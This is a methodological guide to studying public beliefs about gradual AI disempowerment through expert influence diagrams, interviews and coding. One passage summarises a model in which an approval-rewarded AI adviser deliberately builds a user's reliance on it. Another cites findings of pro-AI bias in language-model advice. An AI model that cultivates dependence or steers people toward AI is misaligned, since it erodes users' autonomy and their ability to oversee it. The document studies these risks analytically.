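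**How the three reinforce one another.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that could let a healthy state correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture correct a bad state, can also spread harm. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

They also think that a rescue can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. The payments protect people from poverty, but people now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. This gives the government leverage over them, and their welfare depends on it continuing to behave well. The argument is about incentives and doesn't predict when this would happen, and Jedlička's objection that resistance would slow the process applies to every step.

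### A worked diagram

The diagram below is an invented example that no expert panel has reviewed. It concerns a town whose council is deciding how far software may take over benefit claims. The right-hand column gives one measurable definition of each node.

| Node | One possible measure |
|---|---|
| 1. AI capability and price | Cost of a drafted claim that is as accurate as a trained officer's |
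| 2. Tasks handed to AI | Share of claims that the software drafts |
| 3. Practice people get | Share of claims that officers work out unaided |
| 4. Skill they keep | Score on test claims without the software |
| 5. Ability to check AI or do without it | Share of planted errors that officers catch |
| 6. Cost of withdrawing AI | Money and months needed to work normally without it |
| 7. Share of production needing human labour | Wages as a share of national income |
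| 8. Reliance of firms and states on people's work and taxes | Output lost in a strike, and share of public revenue from taxes on wages |
| 9. Bargaining power of workers and citizens | Concessions that a threat to strike or vote officials out can win |
| 10. Responsiveness of institutions | How often policy changes when a clear majority wants it to |
| 11. Rules on AI use | Share of claims that officers must decide themselves |
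| 12. People's influence over their future | How differently things would go if people wanted something else |

The links form two chains that start from the same place, and both end at node 12.

- **Dependence:** 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 2 (next year)
- **Lost leverage:** 2 → 7 → 8 → 9 → 10 → 11 → 2 (next year)
- **Outcome:** 5 → 12 and 10 → 12

Nodes 1 to 11 are chance nodes and node 12 is the outcome. The decision node depends on the audience, so the team adds it last. The benefits officer decides how many claims to do by hand, and an arrow runs from that decision to node 3. A voter decides how to vote, with an arrow to node 11. A union that negotiates for a minimum number of trained staff can affect node 5 directly. For the employer, node 2 is itself the decision.

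Node 2 has to work at two scales. One office's purchases affect its own officers' practice but not the whole country's need for labour, so the link from 2 to 7 refers to what most employers do together. A team writing only for benefits officers could delete nodes 7 to 10 without losing anything the officers need.

The diagram has no node for culture. A team could add "what people want" with an arrow from node 2 and arrows to nodes 9 and 12. The new node probably would not change how a resident votes on a staffing rule, but it might be the most important one for a parent deciding whether a child may have an AI companion. If Sahoo is right that people may not feel a cultural loss, a satisfaction survey would measure node 12 poorly.

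### How well the evidence supports each link

The grades are the three introduced earlier for labelled links, and they are provisional.

| Link | Why it might hold | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Employers hand over work when a machine does it well enough for less | Observed repeatedly |
| 2 → 3 | An officer does not work out a claim that the software drafts for her | Nearly true by definition |
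| 3 → 4 | People get worse at things they stop doing | Similar cases |
| 4 → 5 | Someone who can no longer decide a claim will miss errors in a draft | Similar cases |
| 5 → 6 | Before it can stop using the software, the council must retrain or hire staff | Similar cases |
| 6 → 2, next year | A council that cannot afford to stop renews the contract and adds tasks to it | Argued only |
| 2 → 7 | If AI can also do the new jobs, production needs fewer people | Argued only |
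| 7 → 8 | With fewer wages to pay, firms need people less and states collect less tax from them | Similar cases |
| 8 → 9 | A strike matters less if the work continues without the strikers | Similar cases |
| 9 → 10 | Governments pay more attention to people whose cooperation they need | Similar cases, disputed |
| 10 → 11 | A responsive council adopts the limits on AI that residents want | Argued only |
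| 11 → 2, next year | A rule that reserves claims for officers limits what the software gets | Similar cases |
| 5 → 12 | A town that cannot check or stop its software has to accept the results | Argued only |
| 10 → 12 | People have influence if institutions act on what they want | Partly true by definition |

**From AI use to lost skill (2 → 3 → 4).** The whole dependence chain rests on these two links. Kulveit and colleagues make a slightly different claim, that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task. They call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it means training can shrink before the software arrives. If they are right, the diagram also needs an arrow from node 1 directly to node 3. Their claim is about incentives, and they do not measure anyone's skill.

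The middle grade for the link from practice to skill therefore rests on ordinary experience, such as forgetting a language one no longer speaks. Such experience suggests that skills fade without practice, but not how fast, or whether checking drafts is enough practice to keep them. A direct test would have officers decide fresh claims without the software, once before it arrives and every year afterwards, and compare their results with those of officers in a town that did not buy it. Before finalizing the grade, a team should look for trials of this kind in its audience's own occupation, because results may not carry over from students or doctors to clerks, or from one generation of software to the next.

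**From difficult withdrawal to more AI use (6 → 2).** The difficulty of withdrawing explains why a council keeps its software, but not why it would hand over more work. Another workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), suggests one reason. Governments bypass human judgment when they see it as a slow and expensive bottleneck. Their staff then lose the ability to challenge the system, which makes further delegation look even more sensible. Repeated crises make this worse by pulling analysts away from long-term work until it becomes impossible to organise.

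Sahoo simulated this loop, and human capacity passed the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast for a real government. The loop is still plausible enough to keep in the diagram at the lowest grade.

**From AI use to less need for labour (2 → 7).** Labour's steady 60% share counts against this link. A century of machines did not reduce it, so a forecaster relying only on the past would expect AI not to reduce it either. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. The dispute is therefore about whether people will remain better or cheaper than AI at any large class of paid work. If they do, the lost-leverage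 chain stops at its first link.

**From bargaining power to responsive institutions (9 → 10).** Rentier states are the closest observed case, but they are an imperfect test. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so wealth that does not depend on citizens may do less damage where strong institutions already exist. This would be hopeful for today's democracies, although even an oil state still needs human police and officials.

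The diagram is probably also missing arrows into node 11. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money opposing rules on AI, so handing tasks to AI may influence the rules directly, not only by weakening people's bargaining power.

**From responsive institutions to influence (10 → 12).** Choosing human influence as the outcome node also involves a value judgment. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. Barrett and Baum assumed for their analysis, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not inherently catastrophic. Someone who accepts that assumption might replace node 12 with health or income, and the diagram would then support different choices.

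### Feedback over time

Barrett and Baum describe influence diagrams as Bayesian networks (diagrams in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors pointing to it) with decisions added. Influence diagrams allow no loops, because a factor in a loop would help to cause itself at the same moment. Feedback can still be included by drawing the diagram once for each year and running the feedback links into the following year's copy. High withdrawal costs and the rules in place this year both affect how many tasks go to AI next year. Within a year, every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, which makes it easy to check that there are no loops. Only 6 → 2 and 11 → 2 run from a higher number to a lower one, so only they cross into the next year.

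A causal loop diagram, a related kind of drawing, does allow circles. *Collective learning for resilience in Global South cities* built its loops from variables listed by people interviewed about floods and health. Such a diagram shows feedback clearly, but a team that wants to calculate anything still has to put the steps in time order.

The link from practice to skill shows why the years matter. Suppose that an officer's skill is 1 when she decides every claim herself. Each year she keeps 80% of her skill and gains 0.2 times the share of claims she still does by hand. If she does all of them, she stays at 1. The council then buys the software and she does only a fifth by hand. The rule becomes

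skill next year = 0.8 × skill this year + 0.04

Her skill falls from 1 to 0.84, then 0.71, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.2. The numbers are invented, but a skill declines gradually towards a floor whenever people lose a fixed share of it each year and replace only part of it.

No single event signals the decline in the officer's skill. The largest annual drop, 0.16, comes first, and every later drop is smaller. If she needs a skill of at least 0.5 to notice a serious error in a draft, she falls below that level in the fifth year, when the software, staff and caseload may be the same as the year before. If the council noticed at once and gave all the claims back to her, she would need another five years to reach 0.82, assuming she did not retire first.

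How fast skill changes determines how much time the council has, but the level an officer ends up at depends on how much she practises. If skill changed more slowly, so that each year she kept 95% of it and gained only 0.05 times the share of claims she does by hand, doing every claim would still hold her at 1. With a fifth of the claims, she would stay above 0.5 until the twentieth year, but she would still end up at 0.2. To keep her above 0.5 permanently, the council would have to leave her more than half the claims.

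The rule so far leaves out the feedback link, in which officers who feel less able may pass on more of their remaining claims. Suppose the share of claims an officer does by hand is a fifth of her current skill, so that at half skill she does only a tenth. Her skill then shrinks by 16% every year and keeps falling towards zero.

| Year | Skill if she always does a fifth by hand | Skill if she does less as she gets worse |
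|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The two columns are almost the same for three years, so the council could not learn from a three-year pilot study whether its officers would become weak at the job or unable to do it at all. The council could find out sooner by asking officers why they passed a claim to the software.

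Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, used an equation of the same form for a different loop. In his model, a person follows an AI adviser's suggestion with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε next round = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades with disuse, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η / (η + δ). With invented values of 0.2 for η and 0.05 for δ, the person ends up following the advice 80% of the time. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the route alone.

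Oberman then asked when an adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange would do best by deliberately building up a person's reliance on it. This depends on how far ahead the reward counts. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance on purpose in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much control the person can lose. Neither remedy restores what the person has already lost.

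These results are proofs about a model that Oberman calls a caricature, not observations of people. They still suggest adding an arrow to the worked diagram from tasks handed to AI this year to tasks handed to AI next year, since habit can deepen dependence even in someone whose skill is intact. They also suggest that node 11 should include rules limiting how long an assistant remembers its user, which may work where limits on what it says do not. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out the fading of people's unassisted ability, so a full account of dependence would need both equations.

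### Common faults

Specialists tend to ask for more nodes, and each request sounds reasonable. But a diagram with 40 nodes has 1,560 possible arrows, which no reviewer will consider one by one, and researchers must later search every interview for all 40 ideas. Chip prices can go into node 1, because giving them their own node would not change anyone's choice in the town hall. A team that cannot delete any nodes is probably writing for two audiences at once.

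"Trust", "society" and "AI progress" are too vague to be good nodes, because two experts can agree that trust affects society while having opposite effects in mind. A node is clear enough if someone who knew every fact about the town next year could give its value without asking what the words mean. Node 5 in the worked diagram barely passes this test because it combines two abilities, checking the software and working without it, and an officer might keep the first for longer. The team should split the node if any option would protect only one of these abilities.

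A diagram can also be vague about where it applies. The radon diagram in *Risk Analysis and Human Behavior* covers only homes with a crawl space, the low gap some houses have under the floor. A diagram for a benefits office should likewise state what software it covers.

The team should draw an arrow only if changing the first factor, and leaving everything else alone, would change the second. Suppose a survey found that towns with more AI software had less skilled benefits officers. That correlation would not be enough to justify the chain from node 2 to node 4, because towns that could not recruit skilled officers may have bought the software for that reason, or a budget cut may have caused both. If switching off the software would leave a council's officers no better at the job five years later, the arrow does not belong there.

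## Interviewing lay people without teaching them

Researchers need the expert diagram before they write interview questions, because it lists the topics to cover, but they have to keep its contents from the people they interview. In *Mental Models Interviews*, the handbook's chapter on this step, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) want people to talk as much as possible about how they think about the risk, while the interviewer introduces as few outside ideas and terms as possible. This is difficult because most questions contain information. If an interviewer asks a benefits officer whether people lose their skill when software drafts their claims, the officer learns that somebody thinks so. If she makes the same point ten minutes later, the researchers can't tell whether she already believed it.

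### From open questions to directed ones

The interviewer begins with one open invitation, lets the person answer at any length, and then returns to each thing they mentioned with a neutral prompt, such as "Can you tell me more about that?" Once these prompts bring out nothing new, the interviewer asks directed questions about any part of exposure, effects and mitigation that the person has not mentioned. Last, the interviewer introduces the experts' terms and asks what each one means to the person, without explaining it.

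An interviewer can move from general questions to specific ones but cannot go back, as a study of smart meters shows. Utility companies were installing the meters to track electricity use over short intervals so that they could charge more at peak hours. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that the interviewers began by asking what people had heard about smart meters. People were favourable, but they expected the meter to show how much electricity each appliance used and to suggest ways to save. An early question about peak prices would have revealed what the meters were for, and people would have revised their expectations before the interviewers recorded them. The utilities might then never have learned that customers welcomed the meters for features the meters did not have.

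The transcript should show at which stage each belief came up, because a belief given in reply to the opening question is better evidence of what the person already thought than the same belief given in reply to a directed question. The order of beliefs within the open part is also worth keeping. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a study of German opinion on migration, note that researchers usually treat the considerations that come to mind first as a sign of what matters to a person.

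### How the interviewer should behave

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend that interviewers, like social workers and anthropologists, keep an encouraging tone even when they hear something that seems wrong or immoral. When a person searches for a word, the interviewer waits and does not supply it. Specialists find it hardest not to explain, so the radon researchers replaced their engineering students with a nurse. Interviewers can correct dangerous mistakes after the interview. After interviews about HIV, for example, interviewers gave adolescents the number of the national AIDS hotline.

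Ethics boards sometimes require researchers to tell people that they can skip questions, or leave early and still be paid. In many years of interviewing, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom found no sign that people take up the offer, as some of their colleagues had feared. Confidentiality needs particular care when the subject is AI at work. An officer may admit that she approves drafts without reading them, so the team should keep names off the recordings and avoid recruiting through her manager.

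### Focus groups, phone calls and drawings

A focus group lets researchers hear eight people at once, but participants tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group does not share, and those are often the beliefs the researchers need. In one comparison, what people said about the value of natural resources differed systematically depending on whether they spoke in a group or alone. Groups are better for studying how people decide together, so a union could use one to rank its demands.

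People may be especially guarded about AI in front of colleagues. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude language models, reported in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* that 69% of 1,000 interviewees from a broad range of occupations mentioned the social stigma that can come with using AI at work. One fact-checker had kept silent when a colleague said they hated AI.

Some researchers have found that people disclose more by phone than face to face because they feel more anonymous, others that they disclose less because the interviewer seems more distant, and others that it makes no difference. Phone interviewers can read the protocol as they go and follow it more closely, and they can reach people far away, as a team in Pennsylvania did when it interviewed Florida residents about hurricanes. But they cannot see that someone looks tired or confused. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest that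 the interviewer's experience may matter more than whether the interview is by phone or face to face.

Drawing can help people who find it hard to explain causes in words. In *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), researchers asked 31 people in New Zealand where they thought uncertainty in hazard science came from. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped them, and drew links between the groups if they saw any. People on Zoom did the same on a shared whiteboard. The researchers did not define uncertainty and had one standard prompt for anyone who got stuck.

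People with more scientific training produced better organised maps. This may mean their beliefs were better organised, or only that they were more used to drawing diagrams, so a sparse map does not prove sparse beliefs. Asking people for links can also prompt them to invent some. It is safer to introduce the notes after the open conversation and to let people write every note themselves.

The interviewer can also hand over a small stack of photographs, perhaps of a payslip, a classroom, a polling station and a call centre, and ask which of them have anything to do with AI and why. Someone who picks the polling station has to explain the connection, which brings out a belief that might not have come up in conversation. Because each picture also suggests an idea, the interviewer should show them only after the directed questions.

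### Choosing the opening question

An interviewer could plausibly open a conversation about slow AI change by asking what comes to mind when the person hears "AI", how decisions get made at their work, or what would happen if someone switched the AI off.

Asking about "AI" by name is quick and shows what the person means by the word. But people will probably talk about whatever they know from the news or their phones, and an officer who calls her claims software "the system" may never mention it. People also argue about AI in public, so some will begin by defending or attacking the technology in general and say little about how it might change their skills or their influence.

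Asking what would happen if someone switched the software off addresses two nodes of the worked diagram, the ability to do without AI and the cost of withdrawing it. An officer can answer immediately, since most people have experienced a computer failure. But the question suggests that something would go wrong. Someone who had never thought of the software as hard to remove will think so for the rest of the interview, and that is the belief the study set out to measure.

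"Tell me how decisions get made at your work" mentions neither AI nor harm, so any mention of AI comes from the interviewee. The question also suits the lost-leverage chain, because people who explain how decisions get made tend to mention who has to be consulted and whom the boss can ignore. It is still the best opening of the three, although some people will spend ten minutes on their manager's habits, and people without jobs need a different version, which can ask about decisions on their housing or benefits. The question about switching off works well later, when it can no longer influence answers in the open part.

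This comparison rests on reasoning, and a team should try each opening on three or four people before settling on one.

### Two difficulties with slow AI change

Interviewers studying beliefs about radon could name the hazard, because people who had heard of radon were all talking about the same gas. But "AI" may mean a chatbot, a robot from a film, or software that flags suspicious claims, so two people who say that AI will take over might be predicting different things. When a person first uses the word, the interviewer should therefore ask what they have in mind, and then stick to the person's own term. If the team needs answers about one system, the interviewer can describe what it does ("the software that drafts the letters") and let the person decide whether it counts as AI.

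The other difficulty is that a gradual change leaves no single event to remember. Interviewers can use dates from the person's own life, such as the week they started the job, and ask how the work went then and how it goes now. They can also ask about small events, such as the last time the software failed, the last time the officer disagreed with it, or the retirement of the colleague who knew the old rules.

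When people describe a slow harm, the interviewer should ask whether they have seen it or expect it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* made this distinction in interviews with Claude users. About 17% of them worried that AI would weaken people's thinking, and nearly half of those had seen it happen. Of the 18% who raised economic displacement, fewer than a quarter had seen it.

Even careful interviews record what people believe about their use of AI, which may differ from what they do. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals, 65% said AI's main role in their work was to help them with tasks, and 35% said it did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, the AI helped with tasks in 47% and did them in 49%. The two samples differed, so the gap does not prove that people misjudge their own use. Still, a team that wants to know how much practice officers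 get should count the claims officers decide by hand.

### A short protocol

The example questions below are for a study of dependence and lost leverage. The last column refers to the numbered nodes in the worked diagram.

| Stage | What the interviewer says | What to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me how decisions get made at your work." | Anything, in the person's own words |
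| Neutral prompts | "Can you tell me more about that?" "How does that come about?" "Is there anything else?" | Links that the person draws unaided |
| Change | "Think back to when you started there. What, if anything, is different now?" | Whether software comes up at all |
| AI | "Does AI come into any of this?" If so: "What sort of thing do you mean by AI?" | The person's meaning of the word |
| Exposure | "How does a task come to go to software rather than to a person?" | 1, 2 |
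| Effects on the work | "What difference, if any, does that make to the people who used to do it?" "What would happen if someone switched the software off for a month?" | 3 to 6 |
| Effects on leverage | "When people like you want an employer or the government to change something, what makes them listen?" "Do you expect that to stay the same?" | 7 to 10 |
| What can be done | "Is there anything you would change? Who could do it?" | 11, 12 |
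| Experts' terms | "Some people talk about depending on AI. What, if anything, does that mean to you?" | Words to use or avoid |

Before starting, the interviewer says that there are no right or wrong answers. The interviewer moves to directed questions when two prompts in a row have produced nothing new. Phrases such as "if any" allow the person to say that nothing has changed. The interviewer skips any directed question that the person has already answered, and closes by inviting questions and offering something to read.

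### The NIST protocol

*Reflection of Its Creators*, by Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the protocol they used with 25 members of the public and 20 experts. The first of its nine main questions is "When you hear Artificial Intelligence, or AI, what do you think of?" The others cover, in order, what AI does well and badly, what people are comfortable with it doing, whether they trust it, its future, its effect on people and society, a single word or image for it, a definition in the person's own words, and any other thoughts.

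This is a good instrument for finding out how people see AI as a technology. Both groups answered the same questions, apart from one about the experts' own organisations, so their answers are easy to compare. The interviewers also changed the order of the questions when a topic came up early, which keeps the conversation natural. But this means a topic may have come up unprompted in one interview and in reply to a question in another, and the coders have to keep track of which.

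The protocol has two weaknesses for a study of slow change. First, it includes follow-up questions about data privacy and ethical AI, so the number of people who discussed these topics is weak evidence of how many would have raised them unprompted. "Do you trust AI?" also treats AI as one thing that a person either trusts or does not. Second, and more importantly, hardly any question asks how one thing leads to another, and none asks what anyone could do about a problem. Someone could answer all nine questions without revealing whether they see a connection between software at work and their influence over an employer. The question about daily apps and devices that use AI is worth borrowing because the answers would show how widely a person applies the term.

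### How many interviews are enough

Interviews take a lot of work, so researchers usually stop when new ones bring up no new beliefs, a point they call saturation. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most commonly held beliefs. A sample that size will probably include someone who holds any given common belief, but it can easily miss rare ones.

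Suppose a team picks people at random to interview, and everyone who holds a belief mentions it. If a share p of the population holds the belief, the chance that none of n interviewees mentions it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a belief held by 10% of the population, the chance that none of 15 interviewees mentions it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

| Share who hold the belief | Chance that 15 interviews miss it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of hearing it |
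|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 21% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 86% | 299 |

If 10% of people hold each of 20 beliefs, a team that stops at 15 interviews will miss about four of those beliefs on average. In a town of 50,000 adults, 5,000 people would hold each missed belief.

The real chance of missing a belief is higher, because people don't say everything they believe. If 30% of people hold a belief but only half of them mention it, only 15% of people will mention it, and the chance of missing it rises from 0.5% to 9%.

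Saturation can also mislead. If 10% of people hold a belief, three interviews in a row will miss it 73% of the time, so three interviews with no new beliefs are weak evidence about whether any particular belief remains unheard. They are better evidence about how many remain. If ten unheard beliefs were each held by 10% of people, independently of one another, the chance that three interviews would miss all of them would be only about 4%.

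Rare beliefs that match the expert diagram are less of a concern, because the directed questions cover them and the team can include them in its survey. The team will instead miss rare beliefs that no expert thought of, and a survey cannot measure a belief that nobody knew to ask about. More interviews help, but it usually takes less work to identify who would hold such beliefs. Suppose 10% of the town holds a belief, but half of the residents who have appealed against a decision that software helped to make hold it. Five interviews with people who appealed would miss it only about 3% of the time.

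For the same reason, recruits should come from different backgrounds, even though a small sample cannot represent a population. The NIST study interviewed 25 members of the public, which is more than usual, but 20 of them had at least a bachelor's degree and none was 60 or older. Despite its size, the sample gives little assurance about the beliefs of retired people or those who left school early. Interviewing fifteen friends of one researcher would be worse, since they may well have got their ideas from each other.

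### Signs of a spoiled interview

A team should read the first two or three transcripts before it carries on, and look for these signs.

- The interviewer used a term such as "oversight" before the person did, and the person then took it up. Searching the transcript for each expert term shows who said it first.
- The person asked "Is that right?" and the interviewer answered.
- The interviewer asked two questions at once, and the person replied to only one.
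- The interviewer praised an opinion ("That's a really good point about jobs") and the person went on in the same direction.
- The directed questions began while the person was still bringing up new ideas.
- Answers shrank to a few words well before the end.
- An answer given online reads like an encyclopedia entry, which may mean that a chatbot wrote it.

If an interviewer accidentally prompts the person, everything said before that point is still usable, and the coder can mark later answers as prompted. When someone has little to say about AI, that is a valid result, and the interviewer should not offer hints to get more.

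### Interviews conducted by language models

Language models could remove the limit on the number of interviews. A model can conduct a hundred in a day, and a hundred interviews would have only about a 5% chance of missing a belief held by 3% of people. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models can keep people talking and on the subject but are less reliable at the restraint this kind of interview needs.

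Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to be interviewed by text chat about seeking help with their studies, either by a trained non-expert or by a small language model. The median interview lasted about 28 minutes in both groups. The model asked an average of 31 questions, against 14 from the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text. Coders rated the specificity of the answers at 3.6 out of 5 with the model and 3.8 with people. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Five students, all interviewed by the model, skipped a total of 22 questions. The researchers discarded the model's first four interviews because it had repeated questions and, in one case, produced long irrelevant passages.

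The model in that experiment could only write follow-ups to a fixed list of main questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a voice model more freedom, with an outline and an instruction to ask one question at a time. It interviewed 15 university students about AI. Only 4.9% of its turns asked for more depth on something the person had said, and 28.7% of its turns with questions contained more than one. Participants often answered only the first. The model also took positions, and one of its replies would have failed the checks above twice if a human interviewer had given it. After a student described AI in staff training, the model said this could speed up learning and improve accuracy, and then asked whether "that reliance on AI" had any drawbacks.

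Five of the 15 said they felt more comfortable or willing to share because nobody was judging them. That could help when interviewing an officer who is embarrassed about approving unread drafts. Others shared less because they felt no need to elaborate for a machine. Zhang and colleagues used a model from mid-2025 with a short, simple prompt, so the percentages describe that set-up, and newer models may do better.

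A newer model can be a worse interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues had prepared their interviews about migration for GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In trials, GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they kept GPT-4o. Switching models partway through a study has much the same effect as switching interviewers.

Their study does show what interviewing at scale can reveal. Supporters of two German parties had fairly similar average scores for attitudes to immigration, 5.2 and about 6.5 out of 11. Yet social cohesion made up 19% of what one party's supporters talked about and 9% of what the other's did. Wuttke and colleagues call such contrasts exploratory. The analysis included 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, partly because many dropped out when they had to speak aloud and partly because of a mistake in matching records.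 Typed answers got steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, which would be a problem for a protocol that asks its directed questions late.

When an AI interviews people about AI, they may be polite about AI because they are talking to one, or they may try to provoke it. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its interviews with professionals, who knew that an AI was asking about their use of AI. Using an AI interviewer can also affect how people see the organization that uses it. One of Zhang's participants said that an AI interview suggests the company had no time to sit down with people, and residents might conclude the same about a council that used a chatbot to ask them whether the council still listens.

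The model may also be biased towards AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Changing a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary the models predicted by about 10%, with every other detail the same. These experiments tested advice and estimates, so they do not show that a model would steer an interview, but they are a good reason to check for this.

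A company's choice of questions can bias the answers even if the model adds no bias of its own. Anthropic's survey of Claude users first asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked about concerns as ways AI could develop against that vision. Anthropic acknowledged that this order, and interviewing only people who already used Claude, may have led people to focus on the positive. The 80,508 interviews are valuable for learning what users hope for, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias from a leading question.

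*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which reports on two studies, recommends AI interviewers as a complement for short, focused, low-risk interviews with human oversight. For slow AI risks, people should conduct the first 10 to 15 interviews, and a model could then interview a larger group to look for rarer beliefs. The model should work from fixed main questions, with a check that blocks any message containing two questions or an opinion. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers, which keeps transcripts away from commercial providers. This matters more than usual when interviewees discuss the power of AI companies.

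Before trusting the larger set of AI-led interviews, the team should randomly assign some people to a human interviewer using the same protocol, and compare how many in each group mention a harm or a benefit before being asked about either. Neither Guven's experiment nor Zhang's shows how far an AI interviewer changes what people say about AI, because Guven's included a human comparison but covered a different topic, and Zhang's, which was about AI, had no human comparison.

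## Coding the interviews and measuring the gaps

Twenty interviews can fill several hundred pages of transcript. To compare the transcripts with the expert diagram, researchers attach short labels (codes) to passages and count how many people mentioned each idea.

### Turning the diagram into codes

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom take the first codes from the expert model. Every node gets a code, and every link gets a separate one, because people often know two facts without connecting them. Suppose a benefits officer says the software drafts most of her letters, and twenty minutes later says she has got rusty. She has mentioned nodes 2 and 4 of the worked diagram (tasks handed to AI, and the skill people keep), but she has not said that one caused the other. If she says "I've got rusty because it does all the letters," she has also stated the link.

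Her sentence, though, skips from node 2 to node 4 without mentioning practice. A coder could credit her with both 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 or with neither, and the choice affects her score. The simplest option is to give 2 → 4 its own code, so that the team can count it either way later.

Each code needs a written definition, with an example passage that fits it and one that nearly fits. The definition of 3 → 4 should cover change in both directions, because an officer who keeps up her skill by deciding a few claims herself believes the same thing about practice as one who feels her skill slipping. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* points out that merging synonyms and opposites takes a lot of work and leaves room for the researcher's own views to affect the result.

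Some passages will not fit any code from the diagram, and the team adds new codes for those, especially when people describe a decision that the experts had not considered. *A “mental models” approach to the communication of subsurface hydrology and hazards* (Gibson, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) reprints a diagram from the method's handbook that shows the risk of falling on the stairs. The diagram includes the lighting and the height of the steps, which any home safety specialist would include. It also includes the sleeping habits of the cat, which a specialist might never think of and a resident might consider the main danger.

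Specialists should read the transcripts too and highlight anything that looks like a misunderstanding, since a coder without their training may miss it.

*Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* used this order for 15 interviews about COVID-19 in Norway. One researcher first applied codes from the national public health institute's web pages, then made new codes for whatever was left. Three colleagues read the transcripts and discussed the analysis. Discussion can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether a second person working alone would have chosen the same codes.

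### Do two coders agree?

To check the reliability of the coding, two people independently code the same transcripts. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom first train the coders on similar interviews that are not part of the study, such as the interviewers' practice sessions. They consider 70% agreement relatively good for a complex set of codes, and add that researchers usually correct the figure for chance agreement.

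The correction makes a large difference, as two invented examples show. In both, two coders read the same 100 passages and decide whether each one expresses a particular link. The link in the first example is common.

| Common link | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 20 | 5 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 70 |

The coders agree on 20 + 70 = 90 passages, or 90%. But each of them said yes to 25 passages and no to 75. If they had scattered those answers at random, both would have said yes to about 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of passages and no to about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%. They would have agreed on 62.5% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, measures how far the coders got from luck towards perfect agreement:

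κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many researchers want at least 0.6 or 0.7, though these cut-offs are conventions.

The second link is one that people rarely mention.

| Rare link | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
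| **Coder A: yes** | 2 | 4 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 90 |

Agreement is now higher, at 92%, but kappa is only 0.29 because each coder said no 94 times, so chance alone would give 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% agreement. At least one coder marked the link in ten passages, and both marked it in only two of them. Almost all the agreement comes from passages where neither coder marked the link. If coder B had never marked it, agreement would have risen to 94% and kappa would have fallen to zero.

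Rarely mentioned links are therefore the hardest to code reliably, and in a study of lost leverage they are also the most interesting. Kappa is also unstable when a code is rare. If the two coders, who each marked six passages, had agreed on four of them instead of two, kappa would have been 0.65. A team that relies on a rare link should have the coders review every passage that either of them marked and decide together whether the code applies. With ten passages this takes about an hour. The team should still report the agreement from before that discussion.

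Coders sometimes disagree because two codes are too similar. For example, they could code "They don't listen to us now that they can manage without us" as 8 → 9 (people whom firms need less have less bargaining power) or 9 → 10 (institutions respond less to people with less bargaining power). Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend merging such codes into a broader one. Merging loses detail, and it is a mistake if some experts accept one link and reject the other, because the team could no longer score the interviews against those experts' diagram.

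### Kinds of difference

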